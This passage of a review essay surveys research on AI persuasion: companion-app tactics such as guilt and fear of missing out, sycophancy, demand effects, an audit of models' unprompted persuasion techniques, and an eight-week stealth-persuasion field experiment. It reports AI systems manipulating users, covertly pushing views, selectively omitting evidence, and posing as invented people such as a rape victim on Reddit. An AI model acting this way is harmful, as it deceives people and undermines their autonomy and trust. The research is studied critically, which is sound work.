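Manipulative tactics clearly prolonged conversations with companion apps but added little in policy debates, partly because the two have different goals. A companion app succeeds when someone stays, and people can stay without changing their mind about anything. Facts do little to keep them there, whereas curiosity and politeness can work within seconds.

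Advice about private life also differs from advice about policy because the chatbot gets only one side of the story. In a quarrel between friends, it has one person's account and few outside facts to add. If it leaves out the other friend's point of view, the user may not hear it elsewhere, whereas people regularly hear both sides of a public controversy. This could explain why sycophancy did more harm in personal conflicts than in most of the decisions in Conlon and Schwardmann's study.

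Private or emotional choices are not always easier to manipulate. Across Sabour and colleagues' three agents, people switched to harmful options more often in financial scenarios (49%) than in emotional ones (32%). Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and non-moral decisions, or between decisions with a correct answer and decisions that depended on preference.

Some people may be more susceptible than others. Sabour and colleagues found that participants with lower self-esteem were more likely to switch to harmful financial options. For ethical reasons, the study excluded people whose health made them vulnerable to distress, so the results may understate the risk to them. Companion apps attract people who want emotional support, who may differ from the paid volunteers in most experiments.

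Manipulative tactics remain almost untested in long relationships. In another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, with 1,160 people, the fear-of-missing-out reply worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15. This shows that the tactic needs no close bond, but it is weak evidence about guilt, which usually depends on one. Guilt did not explain why people stayed with a companion they had just met, but it might matter more to someone who has confided in the same companion for a year. When Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, users described reactions resembling grief, a degree of attachment that a 15-minute experiment cannot create.

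## Do paid experiments overstate the role of evidence?

Companion apps, where manipulative tactics have worked best, have to keep people from leaving. Most persuasion experiments don't, because researchers pay people to read and reply for about ten minutes. Chen and colleagues draw on the political scientist John Zaller's point that people must receive a message before they can accept or reject it. Paid experiments ensure that people receive the message, then measure whether they accept it. If facts mainly help people accept a message while emotion mainly gets them to listen, these experiments make facts look more important than they are elsewhere.

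### How the setting could favour facts

Statistics take effort to read, so someone scrolling on a phone may skip them but stop for a frightening story, whereas a paid participant reads both. Researchers also choose the topic and ask participants for their opinion on it first, so participants are already thinking about the issue when they read the arguments. The chatbot is a stranger, so it can make little use of guilt or loyalty. Finally, the experiments usually measure opinions with a rating, and one new fact is reason enough to change a rating by a few points. In the petition experiments, chatbots that left people feeling better informed changed more opinions but did not collect more signatures.

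Ethics rules may also lead experiments to overstate the role of evidence. Linch notes that practical and ethical constraints make it hard for experimenters to bring out a model's full persuasive ability. These constraints probably limit tests of exploitation most, since an ethics board is more likely to approve a chatbot that cites statistics than one that exploits a lonely person's fears.

However, participants in the 2025 political experiments were also paid to talk to storytelling chatbots, which persuaded them no more than chatbots given no strategy. Payment can explain this result only if paid attention helps facts more than stories. That is plausible, but the experiments did not compare paid participants with people who were free to ignore the chatbot. Participants did have some freedom, since Hackenburg and colleagues let them leave early without losing pay, and most kept talking.

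### Are participants only being polite?

Participants may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. Such an effect should depend little on what the chatbot says, as long as its side is clear. But in *Just the Facts*, the chatbot was far less persuasive without facts, even though its side was just as clear.

Two other results are hard to explain by politeness. When Costello and colleagues required a chatbot promoting conspiracy theories to make only true claims, it became much less persuasive, only partly because it sometimes argued against the theories instead. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that warning participants about a campaign chatbot's instructions also made the chatbot less persuasive. Polite participants should have shifted further toward the chatbot's position, because the warning made the desired answer obvious.

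People have also signed real petitions in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* and donated real money in the fundraising experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, rather than only giving ratings. These actions required little of them, though. Linch points out that the donations were fractions of a pound, so the results may not apply to larger gifts, and someone who wanted to please the researchers could have done so by giving 20 pence.

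Demand effects may therefore inflate all the results somewhat, but they don't easily explain why chatbots that used facts did better. Participants may also want to look reasonable. After reading six relevant statistics, they may feel that a sensible person would be persuaded, and so change their rating even though their opinion is the same. This pressure would grow with the number of facts, so comparing chatbots that present more or fewer facts cannot rule it out. However, part of the effect remained weeks later, when participants no longer had a fresh list of facts in front of them, which is evidence against this explanation.

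### How chatbots write when nobody asks them to persuade

Chatbots might rely on facts only because researchers tell them to persuade. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) examines how they write without that instruction. The researchers simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The opening questions came from 40 Reddit posts that discussed politics, marketing or mental health, or asked for simple explanations. One language model played the user, and another labelled each reply using a list of 40 persuasion techniques. In a comparison set, the researchers told the models to be persuasive.

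Without those instructions, all but 3 of 7,657 replies contained at least one technique, compared with 63.4% of 372 popular human comments on the same posts. The table shows how the use of some techniques differed.

| Technique | Share of AI replies minus share of human comments (pp) |
|---|---|
| Logical appeal | +46.3 |
| Framing (stressing one aspect of an issue) | +29.4 |
| Prompting the person to reflect | +18.6 |
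| Citing evidence | +11.2 |
| Encouragement | +9.1 |
| Testimony from non-experts | −7.8 |
| Appeal to negative emotions | −10.3 |

People also used social pressure that was rare or absent in the AI replies, such as threats, urgency and statements about what others would approve of. The AI's style depended on the subject. In mental health conversations, 53.1% of its replies contained encouragement, compared with 19.6% overall.

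Logical appeals were most common, at 82%, in the forum where people ask for simple explanations, so the label evidently covers ordinary explaining. The near-universal rate therefore doesn't mean chatbots are always trying to change people's minds. The human comments were also the most upvoted ones, so they may not be typical.

Poungpeth and colleagues suggest that the difference in style may explain why AI is persuasive, but they acknowledge that using a technique does not show that it works. No real person took part in the conversations, so the audit contains no evidence that anyone was persuaded. It does show that the factual style seen in the experiments is close to how these models normally write. Emotional strategies may therefore have produced weak results simply because current models are less practised at them than at explaining.

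When instructed to persuade, the models became more one-sided rather than more emotional. Their use of framing rose by 18.4 percentage points and logical appeals by 8.4, while the share of replies that encouraged people to reflect fell from about 21% to 3.7%. A model that argues this way still gives reasons but does less to help people examine them.

### The missing real-world effects

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI's influence isn't visible in politics, as it should be if AI were so persuasive. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the 2026 US midterm elections. Republicans spent about 90% of this, yet they lost badly, and Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. Foreign influence operations have also achieved little. In OpenAI's first report on operations that used ChatGPT, none of the five scored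 above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread. Many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants volunteer their attention, probably don't hold their views very strongly, and trust the AI by default. Simon also considers persuasiveness the easy part. He thinks getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still.

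The election results are weak evidence about how AI persuades. AI-generated advertisements work differently from conversations, and Republicans might have done even worse without them. A few campaigns did use chatbots to text voters, but one reported that only 1.7% of the people it targeted replied. Even if the chatbot had changed the votes of a tenth of those who replied, it would have shifted only 0.17% of its targets, too few to detect given a four-point polling error. With so few replies, we also can't tell whether facts or emotional appeals would have worked better.

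Linch also gives more weight to the lack of visible real-world effects than to the experiments, but describes one exception. Researchers in Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The AI accounts changed people's minds more often than about 98% of real users did. The readers were unpaid and did not know they were in an experiment, so neither payment nor a wish to please researchers can explain the result. But they had chosen the topic and asked for counterarguments.

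The AI also posed as invented people, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. Such claims misrepresent evidence and exploit sympathy and trust. The success of these accounts doesn't show that the lies persuaded people, but laboratory experiments that exclude such lies could underestimate how much exploitation adds to persuasion.

### What it costs to start a conversation

Chen and colleagues measured how hard it is to get people to talk with a political chatbot. They recruited people through advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered no payment, advertisements that offered $1 for a conversation, and the paid survey site Prolific. To estimate the cost of persuading one voter, they assumed that each conversation would have the same lasting effect as in their survey experiment, about 5 percentage points.

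| Recruitment method | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement, unpaid | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advertisement, $1 reward | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

They estimated $100 per persuaded voter for video advertisements, so chatbots look cheaper. But this depends on very different assumptions about the two methods. The researchers assumed that chatbots would keep all of their experimental effect in the real world and that videos would keep only 1%, the lowest estimate from 12 experts. The median estimate was 14%. Using that figure gives a different result:

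- Video effect: 5 × 0.14 = 0.7 percentage points
- Cost at 5 cents per view: $0.05 ÷ 0.007 ≈ $7 per persuaded voter

If chatbots also kept only 14% of their effect, the cheapest method would cost about $340 per persuaded voter. Nobody knows what share chatbots keep, so they may not be cheaper.

The response rates do not depend on these assumptions. Of 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, fewer than 1% (73) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Judging from the transcripts, people from Prolific also seemed more persuadable or more willing to engage than those from Meta. A dense factual argument may persuade the few who stay, but a campaign first has to attract them, and appeals to curiosity or outrage might do that better.

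### Eight weeks of quiet arguments

The best field evidence comes from an experiment that paid people to use a chatbot, whether or not they discussed politics with it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 registered US voters access to a general-purpose chatbot and paid them $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations. For some participants, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It could do so only when the subject fitted naturally, at most once per conversation and in one or two sentences. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation in a survey.

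| | Eight weeks of stealth | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Movement towards the chatbot's side (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Equivalent change on a yes-or-no question (pp) | 1 | 21 |
| Typical length of sentences naming basic income, per conversation | 54 words | 212 words |
| Increase in feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade (standard deviations) | 0.13 | 1.55 |

The open conversation worked on voters recruited from electoral records, so large effects are not limited to regular survey takers. But the effects may be larger among regular survey takers. In an earlier test on Prolific, similar conversations moved people by 0.56 standard deviations with one model and 0.82 with another. Politeness could also explain some of the open conversation's effect, since its purpose was much more obvious.

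The stealth effect was small partly because the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten participants never saw it mentioned. But even among people who did receive its arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

Much of the remaining gap could be because the arguments were short and their effects faded. Among people who had a suitable opening within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect of receiving the arguments was 0.14, about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. The mentions were about a quarter as long. This fits Velez and colleagues' suggestion that a chatbot needs room to give reasons. The comparison is only suggestive, because who had a recent opening depended on how people used the chatbot.

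One result seems to count against this explanation, but it is weak evidence. The third of participants expected to have the most openings received 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 in the lowest third, but moved no further. If every conversation had added equally to the overall effect, the top third would have moved only about 0.03 standard deviations more, and the experiment was too small to detect that difference reliably.

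The arguments that work best in a laboratory may also be unwelcome elsewhere. The researchers replayed 437 opening messages with the openly persuasive instructions and used a reward model to predict which replies users would prefer. The model scored the stealth replies 0.41 standard deviations higher than the openly persuasive ones. Yet even the stealth chatbot's users rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. A company that wanted to influence its users might therefore prefer flattery to long arguments. The experiment did not test emotional tactics, however, so it can't show whether they would have persuaded more.

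In an earlier pilot with the same chatbot, longer arguments did have a larger effect. For nine days, whenever social media came up, the chatbot either gave a balanced account of social media's effects on mental health or argued that it was beneficial, citing supportive evidence and leaving out the harms. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations during that period, but the effect had almost disappeared nine weeks later. The researchers did not preregister the pilot, and they were paying participants to complete tasks on the platform at the time.

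The largest changes were in beliefs about facts. People became less likely to agree that heavy social media use harms young people's mental health, or that scientists agree social media is harmful. Support for banning under-16s from social media did not change detectably. Evidence can therefore influence people outside a set debate, and a chatbot that chooses which evidence to present can also change what people think the experts believe.
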